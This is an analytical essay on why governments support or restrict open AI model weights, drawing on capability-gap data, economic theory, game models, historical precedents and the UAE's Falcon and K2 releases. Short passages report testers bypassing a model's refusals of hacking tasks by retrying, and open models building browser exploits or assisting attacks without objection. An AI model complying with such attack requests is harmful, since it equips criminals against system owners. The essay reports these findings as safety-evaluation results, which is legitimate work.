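# Why trailing states favour open AI model weights and leading states drift toward restriction

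## What the claim says and what would count against it

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets these numbers, which determine how the model responds to any input. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers, while others publish them for anyone to download. Since 2023, several governments have paid for such releases, praised them or looked for ways to limit them.

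A popular explanation for why governments differ on open model weights is that they support free release while their country's models are behind and move toward restriction once their country is ahead. On this view, release helps a trailing country because it pools talent and makes a rival's advantage worth less. The United Arab Emirates, France, the United States and China have all taken positions since 2023, so the explanation can be tested against their record, but it must first be stated precisely enough to be proved wrong.

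### Open weights, closed models and hosted access

Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, call a model open-weight if its weights are free to download, use and modify. They describe release as a gradient, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models that anyone can download under varying licences. Few developers also publish the training data and code. Brookings, a Washington think tank, distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, which come with full information about how the developer produced the weights.

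A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini are the best known. Customers get hosted access, meaning that they use an app or their own software to send requests to a model running on the developer's servers. *The best AI you can own is Chinese* (Ferrari, 2026) describes how a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI in January 2026 to hand twenty million ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, to news organisations that were suing it. OpenAI could comply because the conversations sat on its servers. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines leaves no such record with anyone else.

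Those machines may have to be big. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, far more than the models that run on laptops, and needs well over a terabyte of memory even after compression.

Nobody can take back a published weight file. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities, and its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists the controls a developer gives up by publishing weights. The developer of a closed model controls access to it, and so can watch for misuse, ban an account, repair a safeguard that someone has bypassed, or withdraw the model. The safeguard that remains after publication is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and people who hold the weights can often undo it easily. Sometimes they don't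 need to undo it. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. A government that regrets a policy of openness can therefore change it only for future models.

### Four predictions

The reasoning behind the claim is partly commercial. A product that is behind earns little, so its owner loses little by giving it away. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma told GZERO Media that an open model's ecosystem is "particularly useful for a company trying to catch or displace an incumbent". *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) adds that open weights let a country deploy and adapt models at home and rely less on technology that foreigners control. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) includes prestige, influence and damage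 to American companies' revenue among China's motives.

If that reasoning is right, four things should be true.

1. Trailing states promote release. A government that restricts its own developers' weights while its country is still behind would count against this, and so would one that puts its money only into closed models.
2. Leading states restrict release. Here the counterexample is a government that is ahead and still funds or encourages publication of its country's best models. Support for second-rank models proves less, since a leader gives little away with them.
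3. A state that overtakes its rivals tightens. The prediction fails if the state passes them and goes on supporting release for years. It also fails if the tightening comes before the overtaking, because then the lead cannot have caused it.
4. A state that falls behind loosens. Evidence against this would be a government that loses its lead and keeps its limits, or adds new ones.

A change of policy within one country, soon after its position changes, is better evidence than a difference between countries because most other things have stayed the same. China and the United States differ in their chips, capital markets and political systems as well as in rank, and any of these could explain a difference in policy. The claim describes a tendency, so one exception would not refute it. Several would, though with only four countries there could not be many.

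### Who is ahead

All of this requires knowing who is ahead, and the answer depends on what one counts.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) gives the most recent figures. It measures how much earlier a publicly available closed model first scored as high as a given open model on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a common scale for models from different years. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The United States therefore leads China by about three months overall but trails it by about three months in open weights.

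That treats China's best open model as its best model overall, which it may not be, since Alibaba kept its largest Qwen models closed from late 2025 until July 2026. Data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, suggest that the approximation is reasonable. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max and Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, both dated 20 April 2026, scored 150.2 and 151.6 on Epoch AI's general index, with error ranges that overlap almost entirely.

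The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The average lag since January 2026 is four months on Epoch AI's index. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, as Raschka notes, which would make the American lead longer than it looks. The lead could also be shorter than it looks, because outside developers keep improving a model after its release. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, the best of these modified versions repeatedly match or beat the official one.

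The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, compares models on a version of the index built from hacking and security tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March scored 157, its GPT-5.5 from April scored 162, and the best closed models in October scored 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

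AISI's July estimate of the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, matched closed models that were four months older. In AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has fewer of them. The AISI and Epoch AI figures come from different tests of different models, so they don't show that the gap widened between July and October.

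Other measures shrink the American lead or reverse it. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported on 23 October that the Chinese model ranked second in the world on a separate Artificial Analysis score. It scored 55 points, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Meinhardt and colleagues report that between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and American developers for 15.8%.

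China is far behind the United States in computing capacity. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. They estimated its power supply from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, and the top of the range is about an eighth. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

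With so many measures, a defender of the claim can explain away almost any counterexample. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open weights while American closed models led the field, which looks like a leading state promoting release. The defender can reply that the United States trails in open weights. That may be the right explanation, but one has to pick the measure before looking at the policy. The natural choice is the general capability of a country's best models, open or closed, because the claim is about protecting an advantage. The ranking in open weights is then a second, separate test. China had still not passed the United States in general capability in December 2026, so the prediction about overtaking has not been strictly tested on that measure for these two countries. It has been tested in open weights, because, as Ferrari notes, the strongest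 open models have come from Chinese companies since 2025.

### Reading a government's stance

A government can do several things about the release of weights. From the most favourable to the least, they are:

- Fund. The government pays for open models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants Washington to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards.
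- Encourage. Officials endorse release in plans and speeches, as President Xi Jinping did in July 2026 when he urged countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI.
- Tolerate. There is no support and no rule.
- Monitor. Officials test models but cannot stop a release. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several Chinese models this way.
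- Register. Developers must notify the state before they publish weights or send them abroad.
- License. Developers need permission.
- Ban. Publication is illegal.

The same government can fund small models and license the strongest. For the claim, its treatment of the strongest ones matters most.

A government is easy to misplace on this scale if it is judged by what its companies do. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights to finish safety work. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing its weights. Both were company decisions. The same caution applies to Chinese openness in general. AI Proem's *China and the US are Running a Different AI Race* attributes it to market forces rather than a grand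 government strategy, while Meinhardt and colleagues think state support played a substantial role but was not the only cause. Alibaba's motive is harder to determine. The company promised to publish its flagship model's weights two days after Xi's speech and three days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, so political encouragement and competitive pressure explain the timing equally well.

The export controls on AI technology that China proposed in October 2026 were a draft, not a law, and GZERO Media reported only that the White House was considering restrictions on Chinese models. Those restrictions would also have applied to a rival's models, and a government that keeps foreign weights out may still be willing to let its own companies publish theirs.

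Other measures limit hosted access but not the weights. In 2025 Germany's data protection authority asked Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek's app, Italy's regulator stopped DeepSeek from processing Italian data, and Australia barred the app from official devices. Ferrari points out that all of these measures dealt with the app sending users' data to China. A downloaded copy of the model running on a German company's own server sends no data elsewhere.

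### Rank or hazard

If a leading state restricts the release of weights, it may be protecting its lead (the rank explanation), or its officials may have decided that the models are too dangerous to publish, regardless of who is ahead (the hazard explanation). The country with the best models usually has the most dangerous ones too, so under either explanation it should restrict release at about the same time, and we can't tell which explanation is right by watching the leading state.

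A trailing state with a dangerous model can be used to test whether rank or danger drives policy. If rank does, its government should keep promoting the release of model weights until the country catches up, whereas if danger does, it should tighten restrictions while the country is still behind.

China in late 2026 comes close to this case. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model used the fixes to identify the flaws and built attacks on six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Bogaart and colleagues add that it needed no human input, and that the web pages it built could read files on a visitor's computer. The same approach failed against Chrome. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objection in a joint British and American test,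 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. CAISI had similarly judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

A country can be behind overall and still be the one whose next release adds the most danger. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the danger that a release adds beyond what people can already do with freely available tools. The stronger American models are closed, and their developers can monitor customers and cut them off, so the best open model may be the best hacking tool available to a criminal who wants to work unobserved. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the closed models can repair their systems before similar abilities become available without the safeguards.

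China is an imperfect test because it leads in open weights. If Beijing tightens its rules, a supporter of the rank explanation can say that it acted as the leader in open weights would. Timing can help distinguish rank from danger as the motive, since a new rule may follow either a change in the rankings or a demonstration of a model's hacking ability. The rule's scope is probably better evidence. Officials worried about danger have reason to single out models with hacking or biological abilities, but little reason to cover technology that is merely valuable.

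## Before 2023: the economic argument for opening from behind

The argument for giving a product away while behind predates large language models, and software companies acted on it in the 1990s. Free release can raise demand for something else the owner sells, bring in outside help, win users, and make a country less dependent on a foreign supplier. Most of the theory is about companies, so the claim about open weights holds for governments only if countries get these benefits too, and if the benefits shrink as a country moves ahead.

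### Making a rival's product cheap

The programmer Joel Spolsky gave a well-known account of the first benefit in his essay *Strategy Letter V* (2002). Complements are goods that people usually buy together, such as computers and operating systems. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises, so cheap flights to Miami fill hotel rooms there. A company therefore gains when its product's complement becomes a commodity, meaning that several sellers offer interchangeable versions and competition pushes the price as low as it can go.

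Spolsky used this to explain why large companies were paying programmers to write free software. IBM was turning into a consulting business, and consulting is a complement of business software. Netscape gave away its web browser in 1994 to sell server software. When it later published the browser's source code, Microsoft's browser was already free, so Netscape could not undercut it on price. Spolsky thought Netscape was trying to prevent a Microsoft monopoly in browsers, which would have let Microsoft raise the cost of using the web in other ways, such as by charging more for Windows. He admitted that this explanation was shaky and that Netscape's managers may not have known what they were doing.

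AI models are an economic complement to cloud computing, chips, phones and consulting. A company that rents out computers wants models to be cheap, because more customers will then rent computers to run them. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) describes how openness brought customers to Google's specialised AI servers. A company whose model earns little can also publish it to take revenue from rivals that depend on selling access to theirs.

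Once a company has a successful model, it has a reason to keep the weights closed, because the model is now its product. Sun Microsystems sold computers, but it developed Java, a language whose programs run on anyone's computer, and so made it easier for customers to buy their hardware elsewhere. A company that earns its money from fees for the best model would repeat Sun's mistake by publishing the weights. However, the incentive depends on where the company's profit comes from, which depends only partly on how its model ranks. A company could have the best model in the world and still earn most of its money from the data centres that run it.

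A company that charges for its product can survive a free rival. Spolsky pointed out that leaving Microsoft Office involves switching costs even when the alternative is free. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. Customers often buy a whole service, including software, support and a contract they trust, so established providers can keep their profits when comparable weights become free. The paper predicts that profits will move to other parts of the industry and that firms selling little besides models will lose the most.

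Free models help a country's cloud companies and manufacturers but hurt any model company that depends on fees, so backing them is an easy choice for ministers in a country with no successful model company. The United States has successful model companies, but it also has most of the world's new AI computing capacity, and free models increase demand for computing. On Spolsky's reasoning, the leading state might therefore gain more from open weights than anyone else, which is the opposite of what the rank explanation predicts. Caixin Global's *The Real Flaw in China's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that a coalition made a similar argument in an open letter, saying that open weights may cut model makers' margins but enlarge the markets for chips, cloud computing and business software.

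### Outside help, users and independence

People who use free software also repair it and add to it, but with AI models the help is less direct. Jamison and Yu (2026) point out in *Competing for the Future of AI* that outside developers mostly contribute training examples, applications and evidence of how people use a model. The owner can use these contributions for the next version. Openness also helps with recruitment, since researchers like to publish and build a reputation.

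A leader gets this help too, but gives up more for it, because its release shows rivals techniques they lack, while a laggard's release shows the leader little it doesn't already know. A country also cannot keep all of the benefit to itself. Anyone in California can download an improvement that a team in Hangzhou publishes, though China keeps the prestige and the skills of the people who did the work.

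Users are also valuable because they find it easier to adopt the next version of a model they know than to switch to an unfamiliar one. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a Hugging Face count from August 2026 of more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Many of the people who made them have learned how Qwen behaves and built tools around it. A company with few customers badly needs such users, while a company with the best model attracts customers anyway and can charge them. A government collects no licence fees in either case, but its country's companies may find it easier to sell to foreigners whose systems already suit their products, and its engineers may have more say over technical standards.

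Independence matters more to states than to companies. A foreign supplier or its government can cut off access to a hosted model, but neither can delete weights that someone has already downloaded. A state with the best models at home doesn't face this risk, so it gains almost no independence from open weights. A trailing state therefore has good reason to want somebody to publish weights, but less reason to publish its own.

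*Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of its 50 language-model projects, 43 have published weights or announced that they will, and only three are clearly closed. Of the 40 that disclose how they built their models, 23 started at least partly from someone else's open weights, most often Meta's Llama. These governments no longer need permission to run a model, but many still depend on an American company for a better one.

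The 43 projects fit the prediction that trailing states promote release, but they are weak evidence for the whole claim. This is because the index leaves out the two leading countries, so the others can't be compared with them, and because projects built on an open model generally publish under that model's licence.

### What Bostrom argued

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined AI openness from a global perspective in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Leading companies then still presented much of their research at conferences. Bostrom used "openness" mainly to mean publishing source code and scientific ideas promptly, and he did not discuss downloadable weights as a separate case.

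Bostrom expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short run because more people could use existing techniques. He found the medium term harder to judge. Companies invest less in research if they cannot profit from it, although they can still gain from being first or from owning a complementary asset.

His main worry was the final stage of a race to build AI far more capable than people. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. Suppose a leader finishes such a system but needs six more months to make it controllable. It can take that time if its lead is long enough, but otherwise it must choose between safety and staying first. Among many close competitors, at least one will probably skip the safety work. The same problem arises if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe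 one.

This makes it harder to distinguish restrictions meant to protect a state's rank from those meant to prevent hazards. A government might protect its lead because it believes that only a leader with time to spare can be careful. An official who believes this would sincerely give both reasons for restricting release.

Bostrom also saw a case for openness that does not depend on being behind. Developers who expect to share the benefits even if they lose the race have less reason to cut corners. Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will control advanced AI. But a project could start open to collect the early benefits, then close before the dangerous stage. Everyone else would know this, so an open policy that the project can reverse is not a credible promise to share.

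Bostrom's reason for switching from open to closed is how near the dangerous technology is, although "open early, close late" sounds like the popular claim about governments. A developer in third place would have the same reason to close as one in first if its own system were dangerous enough.

He also noted that sharing algorithms makes computing power relatively more important, which tends to favour those who are already rich and powerful. This is another reason to doubt that openness always helps the trailing country. China would gain access to the same ideas as the United States but would have far fewer chips to run them on.

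A commenter on the forum post *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* suggests that free models reduce companies' profit from racing but can strengthen governments' national-security motives for it. Without free models, a government that considers itself hopelessly behind might spend its money on other defences instead of racing.

### Formal models of release

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, turned the intuition about laggards into a game. The players can be companies or countries, and each decides whether to publish its model. Player $i$ ends up at position

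$$\mu_i = d_i + \delta_i a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \Delta_{ji} a_j$$

Here $d_i$ is the position the player would reach if nobody published, and $a_i$ is 1 if it publishes and 0 if it does not. The term $\delta_i$ is what it gains from the wider community by publishing, and $\Delta_{ji}$ is what it gains when player $j$ publishes. The game is winner-takes-all, so players care about their distance from the best competitor:

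$$u_i = \mu_i - \max_{j \neq i} \mu_j$$

When all models are closed, a player gains by publishing its own if the community's help is worth more than the boost to its best competitor. Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that players far behind have a reason to publish first, because the leaders will learn little from their models and they will still benefit from the community's help.

The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption about learning. With two players, publishing changes the first player's payoff by $\delta_1 - \Delta_{12}$, and the starting positions cancel out. Being behind then matters only if the leader learns less from the laggard's model than the laggard would from the leader's. This is plausible for most models, but less so when a trailing company invents a cheaper way to train. With more than two players, position can also matter by changing who the best competitor is,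 and the authors warn that the results then become very sensitive to every number in the model.

The winner-takes-all assumption matters just as much. If players cared only about their own progress, every player with something to gain from the community would publish, whatever its rank. Companies chasing the same customers may resemble players in a winner-takes-all game, but a country that wants better hospitals and factories can benefit from AI without coming first.

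Jamison and Yu studied companies' behaviour using data from Hugging Face and model documentation. They estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost. They attribute the rest to later gains, as outside developers help improve the next model and the better model attracts more of them. They infer this by assuming that companies choose the most profitable degree of openness. If something else led companies to publish, such as government pressure, its effect could appear in the estimate as long-term value.

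The best company-level evidence for the popular claim concerns model quality. Jamison and Yu cite earlier research suggesting that incentives to publish fall as a model approaches the frontier. In data on major releases, a 10-point improvement over the best existing open model, on a 100-point scale, was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point drop in the chance that the developer would publish. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) also notes that open models tend to be further from the frontier. Google, for example, publishes small models and keeps its best ones closed. The same study notes that Chinese laboratories are more likely than American ones to release under open licences, which makes the effect of quality hard to separate from that of nationality. This evidence compares models, so it cannot show that a government changes its position when its country moves ahead.

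Xu and colleagues found a case where the relationship changes. In their model, an established developer sells to a company that builds an application, and both know that a competitor will enter the market later. Openness ranges from good documentation to published weights.

If the customer learns little that is specific to the developer's model, it will leave when the competitor arrives, so the developer might as well be fully open and charge a high fee until then. If the customer learns more, it might stay, so the developer withholds information that would make switching easy. Once the customer has enough experience with the model, the developer can risk opening up again, though not completely. An incumbent with loyal customers may therefore be more open than one whose customers are wavering, an exception to the rule that leaders close.

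### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer, or a government deciding on its behalf, has a model some months ahead of the best free one. Publishing the weights brings a benefit of 6. Against that, each month of lead adds 1 in lost advantage, because rivals get for free what would have taken them that month to reach. It also adds 0.5 in marginal risk, because criminals get the new abilities sooner.

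| Lead over the best free model | Forgone advantage | Marginal risk | Total cost | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 months | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 months | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 months | 6 | 3 | 9 | −3 |

Publishing pays only when a developer's lead over the best free model is less than four months. Suppose a developer is six months ahead and keeps its model closed. If a rival then publishes a model that is only three months behind, the developer's lead halves, the cost of publishing falls from 9 to 4.5, and publishing pays, even though neither the developer's own model nor anyone's opinion of the danger has changed. One country's open release can therefore give another country a reason to follow.

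The example also shows why motives are so hard to infer from behaviour. A government that cares only about advantage and one that cares only about danger could both put the cost at 1.5 a month. Both would then publish when their lead is below four months and withhold when it is above. If only the lead changed, no record of their decisions, however long, would distinguish them.

Separating them requires one of the costs to change without the other. Suppose a developer with a five-month lead removes its model's hacking ability, and this eliminates the marginal risk but leaves the commercial advantage unchanged. The cost in the example falls from 7.5 to 5, so publishing becomes worthwhile. A government worried only about danger should then drop its objection, but one worried only about rank has no reason to. A rival's closed model, by contrast, reduces the commercial advantage much more than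 the marginal risk, because its owner can still watch for misuse.

Half a point a month is a crude way to measure danger. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks which people would get a similar capability anyway, and how soon. Sophisticated attackers may steal weights, copy a hosted model by training on its answers, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign release. Many defenders cannot. In the model, each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, so the capability that release adds for a group, at a date $t$ years ahead, is

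$$\Delta C = q\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

where $q$ is how useful the model is to that group and $\lambda$ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year, then, an attacker has about a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute and a defender about 50%. If the model is equally useful to both, release adds more for the defenders.

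Opportunistic attackers change the result because they have almost no other route to the same abilities and therefore get nearly the full benefit of a release. Commey compares hosted access, early access for defenders, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. Although the rates are not measured, the model explains why a foreign release reduces marginal risk: it gives everyone another route, so withholding delays fewer people. It also explains why a short lead can be dangerous if many unskilled criminals could use the abilities in question.

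### Older technologies

If a state's rank drives its policy, the same pattern should appear in technologies before AI. Britain in the industrial revolution seems to be a good case. From the eighteenth century it banned the export of textile machinery, and until 1824 it also forbade skilled workers to emigrate. Some workers evaded the bans. Samuel Slater, for example, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left for America in 1789 and rebuilt the machinery there largely from memory.

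Parliament lifted the ban on exporting machinery in 1843, when Britain was still the world's leading industrial power. The claim predicts that a leader would impose such a ban, but not that it would lift it while still ahead. By then, foreign workshops, especially in Belgium, could build similar machines, which made the ban less useful. Britain's machine makers had also become an industry that wanted to export, even though Manchester's cotton mills benefited from keeping spinning machines from foreigners. Britain's lead alone could not determine which of these interests should prevail. The parallel with open weights is also loose, because the machine makers were selling their technology, not giving it away.

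The timing of American copyright law fits better. The 1790 law covered only citizens and residents, so American publishers could reprint British novels without paying, which Charles Dickens complained about on his tour in 1842. By the time Congress extended protection to some foreigners in 1891, American authors had readers abroad and were competing at home with British books whose authors got nothing. The country had more reason to pay for foreign books once it had more authors of its own to protect. But the United States had been taking other people's work, whereas a trailing state that pays for an open model is giving away its own.

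The German economist Friedrich List made the general argument in 1841. He wrote that Britain had grown rich behind tariffs and was now recommending free trade to everyone else, like someone who climbs to the top and kicks away the ladder. Ha-Joon Chang revived the idea in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), arguing that rich countries discourage poor ones from using policies they once used themselves.

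Britain, the leading state in List's argument, favoured openness. It wanted foreign markets open because its cheaper goods would outsell local ones. The argument is therefore a poor precedent for leaders turning against open AI, though people often cite it as one. The closest equivalent in AI is a leading state that presses other countries to let its companies sell hosted access. List's argument is consistent with that state either publishing its weights or keeping them closed.

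The economist Douglas Irwin objected that Chang studied countries that had grown rich and found tariffs in their past, but did not check whether countries that stayed poor had used them too. A list of trailing states that support open weights has the same weakness if nobody looks for trailing states that don't.

Encryption is the clearest exception to the pattern. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software much like a weapon and restricted its export. In January 2000 it let companies sell most such products abroad after a one-time review, and let people publish encryption source code online if they notified the government. It loosened these rules while it still led the world in software.

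The reasons look much like the terms in the worked example. Strong encryption was already available from foreign companies and as free downloads, so the restrictions cost American firms sales and did little to stop anyone determined to get it. A federal appeals court had also ruled in 1999 that source code was protected speech. The United States was far ahead in software generally, but hardly ahead of the best free encryption. The lead over free alternatives may be the more useful measure for AI too, because a leading state whose models are only slightly better than the free ones has little to protect by keeping them closed.

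### Why Meta stopped publishing its best models

Meta followed both halves of the argument within about three years. It gave the first Llama to researchers in February 2023 and released Llama 2 for commercial use that July. It was behind OpenAI and made its money from advertising in its own apps. In a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained that Meta's business did not depend on selling access to models, and that releasing one gave away little because competitors were so close. He also wanted to avoid depending on another company's closed system, as Meta's apps depended on Apple's. His reasoning combines Spolsky's argument with the fear of depending on a foreign supplier, applied to companies instead of countries.

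In April 2026, Meta introduced Muse Spark through its own apps and a programming interface, without publishing the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had stronger models, so if rank means general capability, Meta withheld the weights while it was behind.

A defender of the rank explanation could reply that Muse Spark should be compared with the best free model, as in the worked example. It may have been ahead of that model. But Llama 3.1 was also ahead of most free alternatives when Meta published it in July 2024. A lead over free models therefore cannot be the whole explanation unless the lead had grown or Meta had come to value it more.

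Meta may well have come to value exclusivity more, since Muse Spark was a hosted product and publishing its weights would have let other companies offer the same thing. Meta's official reason for withholding the weights was danger. Chavez reports that after internal safety reviews, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing." Before Meta added safeguards, the model's chemical and biological abilities had crossed the company's threshold for high risk.

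Wang's statement is some evidence that Meta kept the weights because the model was dangerous, but a company that had decided to sell access would also have had good reason to say so. The phrase "in its current form" makes the explanation testable. If Meta removed the dangerous abilities and published the rest, danger would be the better explanation, but if it still kept the weights, the reason would more likely be money.

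## 2023 to 2026: the UAE and France release open models from behind

Neither the United Arab Emirates nor France has ever had the world's best AI model, so the claim predicts that both governments would promote open weights from 2023 onward. Abu Dhabi's government funds the institutes that train the UAE's main models, so a decision to publish their weights is close to state policy. France's main developer, Mistral, is a private company, and a French minister can support it without caring whether it publishes its weights.

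### Falcon

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which belongs to an Abu Dhabi government research council, unveiled Falcon 40B in March 2023 and published its weights that May. According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Technology Innovation Institute launches open source Falcon 40B*, the model has 40 billion weights, and TII trained it on one trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. The office put the computation at 75% of what OpenAI had used for GPT-3. A standard rule of thumb, six arithmetic operations per weight per token, gives almost the same answer:

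$$C \approx 6ND = 6 \times (4 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{12} = 2.4 \times 10^{23}$$

The UAE's first large model took less computation to train than GPT-3, an American model from 2020. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took an estimated 3.15 × 10²³ floating-point operations.

TII's original licence for Falcon 40B charged companies 10% of any revenue above $1 million a year that they earned from the model. CXO Insight Middle East described this licence as following the principles of the permissive Apache 2.0 software licence. About a week later, TII dropped the royalty and adopted Apache 2.0 itself. TII's *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023) attributes the change to "global demand for inclusive access to AI". TII also had a commercial reason, because Falcon had just edged past Meta's LLaMA on Hugging Face's ranking of open models, as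 *Falcon Ascends* reported, and companies could now use it for free, whereas LLaMA was limited to research.

TII advertised Falcon 40B as first in the world, but the ranking covered only open models, and OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. Falcon 40B led the open models only until July, when Meta released Llama 2, which scored higher.

UAE officials mostly argued that openness would bring prestige and outside help. TII wanted researchers and small companies to build on the model, and it offered computing power to those with the best proposals. It also said that free release would strengthen the UAE's position as a global AI leader. The media office noted that the country ranked 37th of 166 in a United Nations index of technological readiness and expected Falcon to improve its standing. Faisal Al Bannai, who headed the research council, came closest to describing openness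 as a way to devalue a rival's product when he spoke of "disrupting LLM access".

Falcon 180B followed in September 2023. According to the Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement's *ATRC x TAMM*, it was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens with four times the computation used for Llama 2. The department calls the model open-source and royalty-free, but the licence was stricter than Falcon 40B's because anyone selling hosted access needed TII's permission. Abu Dhabi was then setting up AI71, a company that builds products on Falcon, and TII may not have wanted to supply AI71's competitors. The UAE therefore kept some control over its largest model while trailing, though the restriction protected sales and did not stop people downloading the weights.

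In February 2024 the research council committed $300 million to a foundation to support open models. In TII's *UAE’s Technology Innovation Institute Launches ‘Falcon Foundation’*, Al Bannai says the foundation will steer AI toward "greater transparency and accessibility". TII kept publishing models, but they got smaller. Falcon 2 had 11 billion weights in May 2024, the largest Falcon 3 had 10 billion that December, and the largest Falcon-H1 had 34 billion in May 2025. Small models are cheaper to train and easier to run, and a developer can have the best model of its size without matching the biggest laboratories.

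Falcon never made the UAE independent of American suppliers. TII trained the 180B model on Nvidia chips rented from Amazon's cloud, and in May 2025 Amazon (2025) announced that it would help TII and AI71 sell their models and services through the same cloud.

### K2 Think and its Chinese base

The UAE's most prominent releases since 2025 have come from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a state-founded university in Abu Dhabi. On 7 September 2025, the president's website announced that President Mohamed bin Zayed had endorsed K2 Think, "the world's most advanced open-source reasoning model" (mohamedbinzayed.ae, *In recognition of Sheikh Khalifas contribution to advancing science and technology*, 2025). Two days later, MBZUAI and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, launched the model, which has 32 billion weights. MBZUAI said it outperformed models twenty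 times larger (MBZUAI, 2025).

*MBZUAI unveils K2 Think reasoning model based on Qwen 2.5* (Çelebi, 2025) reported that MBZUAI had built the model by further training an open model from Alibaba, a Chinese company. The president had put national prestige behind a model whose most expensive component, the base model, came from Alibaba for free. Another UAE developer, G42, had earlier adapted some of its Arabic Jais models from Meta's Llama 2. Researchers at ETH Zurich also disputed K2 Think's performance claims within days, objecting among other things that some test problems overlapped with the training data.

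MBZUAI then replaced the Chinese base with K2-V2, a 70-billion-weight model that it trained from scratch and published in December 2025. The technical report, *K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025), says that the model outperforms Qwen2.5-72B and approaches Qwen3-235B. Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-72B more than fourteen months earlier and Qwen3-235B about seven months earlier, so by MBZUAI's own comparison the UAE was at least seven months behind the best Chinese open models. The best American models were even further ahead.

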